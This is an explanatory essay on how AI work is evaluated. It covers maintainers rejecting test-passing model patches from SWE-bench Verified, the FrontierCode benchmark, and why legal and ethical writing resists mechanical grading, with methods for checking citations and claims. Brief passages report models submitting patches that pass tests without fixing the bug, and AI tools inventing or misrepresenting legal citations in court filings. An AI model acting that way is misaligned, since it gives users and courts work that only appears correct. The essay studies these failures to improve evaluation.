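A patch can fix a bug without being fit to merge. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 tasks, to decide whether they should be merged. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, and one on pytest, a tool for running tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

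The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would a real contribution, and the researchers did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. The researchers told them that the patches had passed an automated grader and asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any. That made the review more lenient than a normal one.

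Maintainers' decisions vary, so the researchers also submitted 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, and the researchers used this rate as their baseline. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, for example, its adjusted score is 50%, because 34 is half of 68. On this scale, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

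Many of the rejections behind the 68% concerned final details on which maintainers differ, since the maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to a mergeable change on average. The researchers therefore also tried counting a patch as successful if a maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard. The gap between maintainers and tests remained about as large, which suggests that fussiness over details does not explain it.

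The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches did not properly fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only patches of the first two kinds are false accepts. Rejections for poor quality show a limit on the tests' validity, because the tests may have given the right verdict on what the code did but did not measure whether anyone would want to maintain it.

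The mix of reasons for failure changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

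The researchers do not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after a maintainer's comments, and better prompting might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The review was also partly artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers could not use their projects' automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but these differences may reflect the reviewers rather than the projects, since one person reviewed all the Sphinx patches and another reviewed all the pytest patches.

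The study offers only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the estimate is uncertain, and the difference is not statistically significant when the analysis includes only the leading model of each period. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, and later models may do better or worse with maintainers.

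### One issue in 27, or 59.4% of tasks

The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). This is compatible with the result from OpenAI's engineers, who found faults in 59.4% of the tasks they audited in the same benchmark.

Most of the difference arises because OpenAI audited the tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a strong model's failures include a high proportion of unfair tasks. Suppose that 82 of the 500 tasks are unfair and that every model fails them. A model that solves half of the 418 fair tasks fails the other 209, so the unfair tasks make up 28% of its failures. A better model that solves 90% of the fair tasks fails only about 42 of them, so the unfair tasks make up 66% of its failures, which makes those failures weaker evidence of what it cannot do.

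The two groups also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests or description could make a correct solution fail, while the maintainers judged whether a particular failed patch was good. A weaker model may fail an unfair task with a patch that was wrong anyway, in which case the verdict on that patch is still correct.

The rate for the whole benchmark also can't be estimated reliably from these 27 issues, because they came from a pilot and a later check, and the researchers did not select them at random. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, which is 16.4% of all 500 and within that range. This is the more useful figure for the Verified set as a whole, although it counts only the faults that OpenAI's engineers found in the tasks they examined. For the failures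 of a leading model, the figure is closer to 59.4%.

### Putting the maintainer's judgement into the grade

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to grade whether a maintainer would merge a change. The first version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), had 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers built them from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A model receives a short description of the task and the project's general guidelines, much as a human contributor would.

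The maintainer of each project writes a list of criteria and decides which ones are blockers, meaning criteria a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch's score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. The scoring uses several kinds of check.

| What the maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | It runs hidden tests. For complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the names the patch uses. |
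| Does it break anything or violate the project's formatting rules? | It runs the project's own commands, which must finish without an error. |
| Would the model's own tests catch the bug? | It runs them on the unrepaired code, where they must fail. |
| Does the patch change only what it needs to? | It checks which files and how many lines the patch changes, and sometimes a language model reviews where the changes fall. |
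| Is the code well written? | A language model compares it with a written criterion. |

Adapting the tests addresses the pylint problem directly. If a model repairs the diagrams with a function not named `get_annotation`, the grader can change the name in the tests and run them as usual. The drawback is that a language model now edits the tests, and its edits must not let code with a real fault pass.

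One task shows how ordinary tests can miss a fault in code. Many parts of a C++ tool print warnings, and the maintainer asked for a single helper, `LOG_WARNING`, to print all of them to the error stream, the channel that programs use for messages about problems. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes the helper to write warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made this fault a reason to reject the patch. No test of what the program currently prints could detect it, but anyone who reads the patch can see it.

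To test the criteria, each author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference to see whether the grader would reject it. The developers also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out. Lu and colleagues report a rate of false accepts 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but elsewhere in the same announcement they apply the 81% figure to both false accepts and false rejects. Cognition does not plan to publish the tasks, because models might then be trained on them, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing the benchmark as OpenAI audited the public ones.

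Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this method and applies it to larger changes from more projects, with 43% more blockers. Of the eight models in the published comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. Kimi K3 scored lowest at 17.7%. On the previous version, the same eight had scored between 43.9% and 54.6%. These are averages of weighted scores, so 45.5% doesn't mean maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. The lower scores on the new version reflect both harder tasks and stricter grading.

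In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Cognition's reviews often found unusual cases that the merged code handled wrongly, and in one project an agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. UTBoost and SWE-ABS both compare other patches with the merged change, so when that change is faulty, a correct patch may look wrong because it behaves differently.

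The new version also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. A prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in another part, and a thorough agent should fix both, even though the prompt doesn't ask for the second repair. OpenAI counted unstated requirements as a fault in SWE-bench, while Cognition deliberately grades models on them. The difference is whether a competent developer could have worked out the requirement from the task and the surrounding code. Cognition says that an agent can be expected to infer its thoroughness criteria, and in its second audit OpenAI faulted only requirements that a solver could not reasonably infer. No program can decide this, so the people who build a benchmark have to judge each task themselves, and people's judgements about code can differ. Experienced maintainers who were shown changes that their own projects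 had merged would have sent back almost a third of them.

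## Why can a legal brief or an ethical argument not be run like a program?

Maintainers who disagree about merging a patch can still run it and see whether the bug is gone. This works because code usually meets four conditions: people agree on what a correct output must do, someone can run the output or run a program on it, the result arrives soon, and the result depends on the quality of the output and little else.

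The lawyer's deadline function meets all four conditions. The rule is written down, a computer runs the function in a moment, and the date it returns depends only on the code and the due date. Benchmark designers take care to meet the last condition, which is why SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests must fail on the old code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, mentions another condition, that a model must be able to start over and try again. This is easy to overlook because code meets it so easily.

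### A brief and an ethics memo

In a US civil case, either side can ask for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide the case without a trial if the facts that matter are not in dispute. Suppose an AI model writes the employer's summary judgment brief in a discrimination case. Lawyers would agree that the specification should require the brief to address the legal test for each claim, cite real cases and keep to the page limit. They would agree less on which argument to put first, or whether to concede a weak point.

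The brief contains no instructions for a computer to carry out. The closest equivalent to running it is filing it and waiting for the ruling, which may take months. The employer cannot then test whether a different draft would do better with the same judge, because the judge would remember the first. The ruling also depends on the evidence, the law, the opposing brief and the judge.

An ethics memo can't be run like a program either, but for a different reason. Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. Its ethics committee asks for a memo on whether to give the bed to the patient more likely to survive or to draw lots. The committee can follow the advice and will probably know within weeks whether the patient who got the bed survived, so waiting is less of a problem than with the brief.

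If the memo recommends drawing lots and the winner dies, a committee member who wants to save as many lives as possible may count the death against the memo. A member who thinks both patients had an equal claim to the bed will not, because the draw gave each a fair chance. Both know what happened, but they have no agreed specification for judging it. Following hundreds of patients would show how many lives each policy saves, but not how many lives it is right to give up for fairness.

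### What a win in court measures

A court's ruling is a definite result, but it is a slow and imperfect test of a brief, because people can sometimes predict the ruling without reading the brief. In *Does Lawyering Matter?*, Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022) collected the briefs from 444 US employment cases in which a judge had granted or denied summary judgment in full. Employers had filed 98% of the motions, and judges granted 76% of those, so predicting a ruling for the employer every time would have been right in about three-quarters of the cases.

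The rules explain much of this imbalance, because an employee must prove every element of a claim, while an employer can defeat it by showing that one element is missing. The sample also leaves out motions that judges granted only in part, which makes employers look more successful than they were. Even so, if models were evaluated by win rate, one that wrote only for employers could score about 76%, and an equally good one that wrote only for employees about 24%.

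Tippett and colleagues also trained programs to predict the winner from the text of the briefs. Citations were the best predictor, and briefs that cited the same cases as other briefs tended to win. They point out that this is hard to interpret, since a brief may have many citations because the law favours the client or because the client could pay for more research.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reject case outcomes as a standard for judging briefs, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side. Graders who could reliably pick the winning brief from a pair might only be noticing who had the better case, and graders who could not might still be judging the writing accurately.

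Outcomes give some evidence about the quality of briefs when there are many cases. Spencer (2018), in *Words Count*, found that more readable summary-judgment briefs were more likely to succeed, even after controlling for other factors, and that the relationship was stronger in federal courts than in state courts. Random assignment would give firmer evidence because it would spread strong and weak cases evenly between the briefs being compared, but it would require many cases. If a model's briefs raised employers' success rate from 76% to 81%, researchers would need about 1,050 cases with the model's briefs and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, they would learn only how well the model's briefs perform on average, while a client wants to know whether a particular brief is good.

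Researchers can also ask a model to predict a court's ruling and check whether accurate predictions come with good reasoning. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, using recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received the facts of each case, wrote an assessment and predicted whether the court had found a violation. The researchers scored the prediction against the ruling. Three law students separately scored how thoroughly the assessment dealt with each step of the court's legal test, using the court's reasoning for comparison.

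The court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases that the students graded, so a program that always answered "violation" would have predicted 17 rulings correctly. The model predicted 18 correctly with the plainest of the three prompts and 17 with each of the other two. Yet the prompt that set out the legal test step by step produced the most thorough reasoning, with an average score of 4.45 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for the plainest prompt. Across all the graded answers, thoroughness scores averaged 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong, a correlation of 0.08.

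This is weak evidence that reasoning and prediction are unrelated in general. There were few wrong predictions, and the students' scores bunched near the top of the scale, where their agreement was barely better than chance, so a modest relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. The study does show that a respectable accuracy figure can mean little, since reaching 77% required no legal reasoning.

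### How far experts disagree

If a brief cannot be graded by the ruling, other lawyers have to grade it. Researchers have mostly used student exams to measure how much lawyers agree, because many people can grade the same script.

*The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968) used a contracts question that appeared in the final exams of 16 American law schools. Seventeen professors graded the same 80 answers on a five-point scale without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation was .58, so real differences between the answers accounted for 58% of the variance in individual grades. Klein and Hart considered this high agreement.

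The average of all the professors' grades was much more dependable, with a reliability of .96. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k graders when r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = .58, the average of two graders' marks has a reliability of .73, and the average of seventeen has a reliability of .96. The formula assumes that the graders' errors are unrelated and so tend to cancel out. If all the graders overvalue the same thing, averaging will preserve the mistake. There are hints of this in the same study, where the professors' average grade correlated .56 with the length of the answer and .25 with handwriting quality. Two people with no legal training also graded the answers, and their average correlated .63 with the professors'. But length may partly reflect substance. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The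 Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, found that high grades went to students who wrote about the major issues and argued both sides.

A German experiment shows how much an individual student's grade can depend on the grader. For *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (2024; "every grader, a different grade"), Hufeld had 23 people grade 15 scripts from a mock exam in administrative law at the University of Munich. Each script received 15 or 16 grades on the German scale, which runs from 0 to 18 with a pass mark of 4. The graders had a model solution but no instructions on how to award points. On average, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart.

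| Script | Lowest grade | Highest grade | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B8 | 2 | 5 | 3.00 |
| B1 | 2 | 7 | 3.75 |
| B12 | 3 | 11 | 7.20 |
| B5 | 4 | 14 | 8.88 |

Script B1's average grade was below the pass mark, but nine of its sixteen graders passed it. Across the four scripts with failing averages, 27 of the 61 grades were passes.

The figure of 6.47 depends partly on the number of graders, because the gap between the highest and lowest grade grows as more people grade a script. The standard deviation for a script was 1.85 points on average. If the grades follow a normal distribution, two graders chosen at random would differ by about 2 points on average, which is just within the limit for Bavaria's state exam, above which a third grader is brought in. Hufeld estimates that, for a typical script, only 42% of grades fall within one point of the average.

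### Noise, severity and defensible alternatives

Two graders may differ because one is tired or misses a paragraph, or because one is stricter on every script. They may also read the same answer equally carefully and disagree about its worth. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton found that random error and readers' personal preferences together caused more than half the variability in grades for student writing.

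Evaluators can correct for severity if graders mark the same work. In Hufeld's experiment, two people who graded the same ten scripts gave averages of 4.7 and 8.4, and subtracting each person's average would remove that difference. Some disagreement would remain, because the same grader could be the harshest on one script and the most lenient on another. Written instructions also reduce disagreement. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes an experiment in which graders with a point scheme had a spread of 2.94 points, compared with 5.25 for graders without one (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2025, *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*). Some of the usual disagreement must therefore come from graders weighting the parts of an answer differently when they aren't given the weights.

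The remaining disagreement may reflect a real choice between standards. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) asked three Thai bar examiners to grade the same 15 essay answers under the official grading rules. The examiners' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was .75 on the ten answers where the rules were clear and −.34, worse than chance, on the other five.

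Those five answers all addressed when a company is bound by what its director does. Some candidates reached the right conclusion but did not name the statutory exception it rested on. The rules do not specify how many points to deduct for this omission. Examiner A treated it as nearly fatal and gave 1 or 2 points out of 10, while examiners B and C gave 6 to 8. If the three grades were 1, 7 and 7, their average would be 5, a grade none of the examiners would defend. More graders would show how many lawyers hold each view, but wouldn't make the average more correct. With only three examiners, A may simply have been unusual, but A's reading is consistent and the rules do not exclude it.

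Candidates can also legitimately reach different conclusions. A defensible alternative is an answer that departs from the reference answer but competent experts would accept. German law protects such answers in exams that control entry to a profession. Nagl explains that an examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons, but may give it fewer points than a better-argued solution. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Korrekturleitfaden*, a guide for law exam graders, warns that model solutions often contain only one possible route, and that a well-reasoned answer can earn a good grade without following it.

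Coding tasks can also have more than one correct answer, but this usually makes testing less difficult than it does for legal questions. The two correct programs for adding odd numbers returned the same total, so one test could accept both. Two defensible legal answers may reach opposite conclusions. One lawyer might advise the client with the unpaid invoice to sue, and another might advise accepting payment by instalments. A check that requires advice to sue would wrongly reject the second lawyer's letter, while a check that accepts either conclusion would also pass a letter that gives terrible reasons for it. To avoid both errors, someone has to judge the reasons.

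Lawyers at least argue from shared statutes and precedents, and a court can settle a question for practical purposes. In ethics, people also disagree about what counts as a good reason. The committee members who differed over the hospital bed may both be careful and consistent, and no higher authority can tell them how to weigh lives against fairness. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have true answers, and even those who think they do have no method for finding them that their opponents accept. Some memos are still better than others, since both members would fault one that misreported the patients' chances or contradicted itself.

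### Can effort make any task checkable?

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), describes checkability as a matter of degree. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, which he calls asymmetry of verification. Solving a sudoku takes a long time, but a finished one is easy to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much effort to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. A person can invent a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

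Wei's main practical point is that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. A mathematics problem becomes trivial to check once someone has written an answer key, and a programming problem once someone has written good tests. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Under what he calls verifier's law, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. On this view, a legal brief is hard to check because people have not yet prepared enough, or because preparing takes a lot of work.

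The German point scheme offers some support, since it brought graders closer to agreement. Wei's argument from history is less convincing. He notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them, but this is weak evidence about hard-to-verify tasks, which seldom became popular benchmarks. He also underestimates how hard some of his easy cases are to verify. He writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram is working properly, but a layperson would be unlikely to have found the Django fault that appeared only when a database password was a number.

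The opposing view is that a set of checks always misses part of what makes work good, however much effort people put into it. Yang and colleagues review grading research suggesting that experienced evaluators recognise features of good work that they find hard to list beforehand. In legal writing, these might include strategic judgement and persuasive force. Graders using a rubric, or list of criteria, are directed to what its author expected and may miss other features.

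One case in the human rights study concerned a Turkish prison's treatment of printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court accepted that staff could not reasonably be expected to check large quantities of them for hidden messages, and found the restriction proportionate. GPT-5.4 discussed proportionality but missed this practical point, and its discussion scored 2 out of 5. A check for whether the proportionality step was present would have passed the answer. Across the study, Raina and colleagues report that 96% to 100% of the required steps were present, depending on the prompt, though the model often handled them superficially.

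Someone who shares Wei's view could suggest that the evaluator add a check for whether the answer considers the burden on prison staff. That would work for this case, but someone has to read the case closely to know that the point matters, and the check would be useless in a case about a newspaper. An unusually good answer might also raise a consideration that even the court missed, and nobody would have written a check for it.

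The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of an expert's judgement can be written down before the expert sees the answer. On the evidence so far, point schemes capture enough of that judgement to reduce disagreement, but a better score on a fixed list doesn't prove that the list includes everything important. Tests for code have the same limit, and the maintainers rejected patches that had passed every test.

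### From mathematics to ethics

Mathematics is among the easier subjects to check by program. Once people agree on a formal statement of a theorem, a proof checker accepts any valid proof of it, including one that nobody expected. People still have to review the statement and judge whether the theorem is interesting.

In medicine, people largely agree that recovery is better than death, and the outcome eventually becomes known, but a patient may recover despite bad advice or die despite good advice. Randomised trials address this by comparing groups of patients, though they can take years and measure average effects. To judge a decision about one patient, evaluators rely on other doctors, who may disagree, as the caesarean reviewers did.

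Legal argument is harder to check than most medical treatment. A court gives an authoritative answer, but it usually hears a case only once, and nobody can test a brief on a thousand clients with the same dispute. Ethical argument is the hardest of the three to check because people disagree about the standard it should meet, so even complete knowledge of the consequences might not settle which of two arguments was better.

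These positions describe the central questions of each field, but individual tasks can be far from them. Calculating the last day for filing a claim is legal work, but it can be checked as well as any program. Readers can look up the sources for the survival figures in the hospital memo, whatever they think about drawing lots.

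## Which parts of such writing can still be checked mechanically?

A program can do some of the checking that lawyers do by hand. In this invented example, a lawyer's client has two unpaid invoices, and an AI model writes the following memo under the four headings the lawyer asked for.

> Question: Can our client still sue Carter?
>
> Facts: Carter owed $4,200 and $3,150 on two invoices due on 3 June 2019. He paid $500 on 14 March 2022, which leaves $6,850.
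>
> Analysis: The client had six years to sue, but a part payment "starts the time afresh" (*Ames v. Doyle*). The last day to file is now 14 March 2028.
>
> Advice: Our client should sue. Carter has no good defence.

| Part of the memo | What a program can check | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The headings | All four are there | Whether the analysis answers the question |
| $6,850 | 4,200 + 3,150 − 500 = 6,850 | Whether Carter's $500 was for these invoices |
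| *Ames v. Doyle* | A database of decisions contains the case | Whether the case applies to a debt like Carter's |
| "starts the time afresh" | The decision contains these words | Whether the court was stating the law or repeating one side's argument |
| 14 March 2028 | It is a working day six years after the payment | Whether the payment restarted the six years |
| "Sue" | Nothing | Whether the claim is strong and worth the cost |

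If Carter's $500 was for some other debt, the time to sue ran out on 3 June 2025 and the client has no claim, but the memo would still pass every check in the middle column.

### Invented citations

To check a citation, a program picks out the case's name and reference, looks them up in a database of court decisions, and searches the decision for any words the memo quotes. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that the Free Law Project builds for this. No database is complete, so a case the program can't find may still be real, and a person needs to look into it.

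In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early example of invented citations, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions worldwide that deal with such material. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, and courts had issued roughly 90% of them that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Hicks notes that most involve people who represent themselves.

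These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. They may have grown partly because more judges now look for invented cases. They also leave out errors that no court noticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an error rate from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search a database of real law before they write an answer.

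Charlotin sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented sources. A database lookup catches fabricated material and a text search catches false quotations, but someone has to read the case to catch a misrepresentation. Of the 50 newest entries in early May 2026, 42 involved something fabricated and 15 involved a misrepresented case, but only one involved misrepresentation alone. Misrepresentation may be that rare on its own, but it is also the hardest of the three to notice, so courts may often miss it when no fabricated case has made them suspicious.

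A dispute over legal fees in Delaware, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows how a brief can pass a mechanical check without getting better. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the defendants complained to the court about made-up quotations and made-up points of law in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to revising the brief with an AI tool and filed a corrected version the next day. It dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A program that compares quotations with their sources would have failed the first version and passed the second.

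### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer can contain true, false and irrelevant statements, so a single mark for the whole answer gives little information about any one of them. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review such answers and found that the lawyers typically check one assertion at a time. The researchers' procedure, LeMAJ, does the same for answers to questions about contracts. A language model splits the answer into "legal data points", each a self-contained piece of information, and compares each with the contract. It tags each point as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, then adds any important points that the answer missed. The model's tags can be wrong, so this check is less certain than looking up a citation.

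One of their examples asks for the payment terms in a services contract. The answer contains three points:

- Payment depends on a schedule in another document. (correct)
- Customers must pay invoices within 45 days. (correct)
- An order form may set different terms. (irrelevant)

The model adds a missing point, that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. LeMAJ then calculates three scores:

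correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect) = 2 / (2 + 0) = 1

precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67

recall = correct / (correct + missing) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67

The average of precision and recall (a harmonic mean, called F1) serves as a relevance score, here also 0.67.

LeMAJ's correctness scores correlated .70 with lawyers' scores on contracts from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, but only .26 on the researchers' own contracts. Its relevance scores correlated .35 and .37 on the same two sets. The correctness figures are hard to interpret because typically over 90% of answers were fully correct, so a few verdicts could change the correlation a lot. The researchers had also added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers to the LegalBench set because it had too few.

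Splitting the answers also helped lawyers agree with each other about correctness. Two lawyers agreed 77% of the time when they scored whole answers on a five-point scale, and 88% when they tagged data points instead. Their agreement on relevance barely improved, from 53% to 54%.

This procedure suits false statements better than omissions. The checker can compare a false statement in the answer with the relevant clause. To find an omission, the checker has to search the rest of the contract for anything that bears on the question, then decide whether it matters enough to mention. The lawyers agreed on such judgements of relevance only about half the time.

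Omissions are also common. In one set of answers about the researchers' own contracts, lawyers marked 24 points as incorrect and 857 as missing. Claude Haiku, a small model, tagged the same answers and reported 445 missing points and no incorrect ones, so a weak checker can overlook false statements as well as omissions. The larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closer to the lawyers' totals, with 41 incorrect and 785 missing, though it may not have found the same points.

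An expert can make omissions easier to find by listing the required points in advance. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) does this with DeCE, a method tested on 224 questions about US law. Each question has a reference answer in which legal editors separate required information from helpful additions. To measure recall, a language model turns the required information into a list of criteria and checks whether the answer being judged meets each one. To measure precision, it splits that answer into elements and checks whether the reference answer supports them.

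In their example, about the expert statements that a patient must serve in a Minnesota malpractice case, the answer meets 3 of 4 criteria and the reference supports 4 of its 6 elements. Recall is 0.75 and precision 0.67. The researchers combine them in a score called F2, which gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall) = 0.73

Across 100 answers by five models, DeCE's F2 scores correlated .78 with legal experts' scores. When a language model instead gave each answer a single mark from 0 to 4, the correlation was only .35. Only one expert scored each answer, so the study can't show whether DeCE agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other.

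Once the required points were listed, DeCE judged omissions more reliably than unsupported statements. Its recall scores correlated with the experts' at .80 and its precision scores at .69. Yu and colleagues explain that a legal question often has valid citations that the reference answer doesn't mention, and DeCE counts these as unsupported. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had a median recall of about 1 but a median precision of about 0.42, and some of the statements that lowered its precision may have been legally correct.

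### Comparing the words

A method that takes much less work is to score an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer, as researchers once did for code with BLEU. ROUGE is a similar score that puts more weight on how much of the reference appears in the answer. Suppose the reference for the memo contains the sentence "The payment restarted the six-year period, so the client can sue." Changing "can" to "cannot" reverses the advice but leaves ten of the eleven words the same. "Because Carter paid something in 2022, there is still time to file" gives the right advice but shares no words with the reference sentence.

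Similar wording is evidently a poor sign of legal quality, just as it was a poor sign that a program worked. Nagl reports that ROUGE scores for legal summaries correlated only .13 to .21 with experts' scores. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, did even worse at .07. In another study that Nagl cites, of models writing case-law analyses, the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations. Enguehard et al. and Yu et al. tested BLEU and ROUGE on legal answers and found correlations with experts' judgements of at most .25.

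### Questions with a fixed list of answers

A closed-format question avoids these difficulties by limiting the possible answers. For example, an examiner could ask whether a part payment restarts the six years, and a program could mark the yes-or-no reply. On 1 October 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard were Claude Fable 5 with 88.56%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 86.02%, so the benchmark barely separates models released more than a year apart. The scores alone don't show whether the questions that models still get wrong are hard or whether some have a wrong answer in the key.

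A closed question also reveals which issue matters. Someone asked about part payment already knows that part payment matters, but the memo's author had to notice a $500 transfer in the client's records and realise that it might save the claim.

In an older experiment that Nagl describes, GPT-4's help raised law students' scores on multiple-choice questions by 29 percentile points, which would take an average student from the 50th percentile to the 79th, but made no difference on essays. Anyone who had used the multiple-choice results to predict the essay results would have been badly wrong, though today's models might well help with essays.

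### Hiding an answer that already exists

Researchers can also create a question with a known answer by hiding part of a real document. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a clause from each of three signed contracts and asked people and models to work out what it had provided. One question concerns a contract between a rapper and a booking agency. The rapper slips and falls shortly before a concert and has to cancel. Respondents see the rest of the contract and choose one of four answers on whether the agency still gets its commission. The hidden clause gives the agency its full commission unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation, so the correct answer is that the agency gets paid in full.

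Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Lay readers were right 55% of the time, lawyers 59%, and six language models 88%. The same models scored 87% on another 119 contracts. Two of the models had published training cutoffs, and they did as well on contracts filed after those dates as overall, so their scores probably didn't come from memorized text.

The models did much better on ordinary terms than on unusual ones. They were right 93.6% of the time when another model classified the hidden clause as following the usual practice or legal default, and 59.8% when it classified the clause as departing from it. All six models missed the same five contracts, and the hidden clause in each reversed the usual rule.

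Arbel and Hoffman's method provides right answers for testing whether a reader can recover what the parties to a contract wrote. This partly answers critics who had argued that nobody can test whether a model interprets a contract correctly, because there is no accessible source of right answers. The method's question is narrower, because what the parties wrote may differ from what would have been fair. It also can't provide an answer where the parties never agreed. Real gaps may be harder to fill than gaps made by removing a clause, because a removed clause can leave traces elsewhere in the contract. For example, another section of the rapper's contract states that a cancellation does not affect the agency's right to commission.

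### Changing the facts and asking again

Metamorphic testing checks a program's answers against a known relation between the right answers to different questions, so it needs no answer key. For example, sin x = sin(π − x) for every x. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can run a program on 1.2 and on π − 1.2, which is about 1.94. If the results differ by more than a rounding error, at least one is wrong. Matching results could still both be wrong, since a program that always returned 0 would pass.

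The memo can be tested the same way. If the debtor's name changes from Carter to Chowdhury, the advice should stay the same. If Carter never paid the $500, the last day to file should move back to 3 June 2025, and the memo should no longer advise suing. Grange recommends both kinds of test to law firms in *How law firms can truly know if AI works*. A reference to someone's race or gender should not affect the answer where it is legally irrelevant, but a change of jurisdiction should change the answer appropriately.

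Such a test can reveal a fault that is invisible in any single answer. A model might advise suing Carter but accepting instalments from Chowdhury on identical facts. Competent lawyers could defend either piece of advice, so a reviewer who saw only one memo would have no reason to object. The fault is that the advice changed with the name. The tester still needs legal knowledge to tell which facts are irrelevant and which are decisive.

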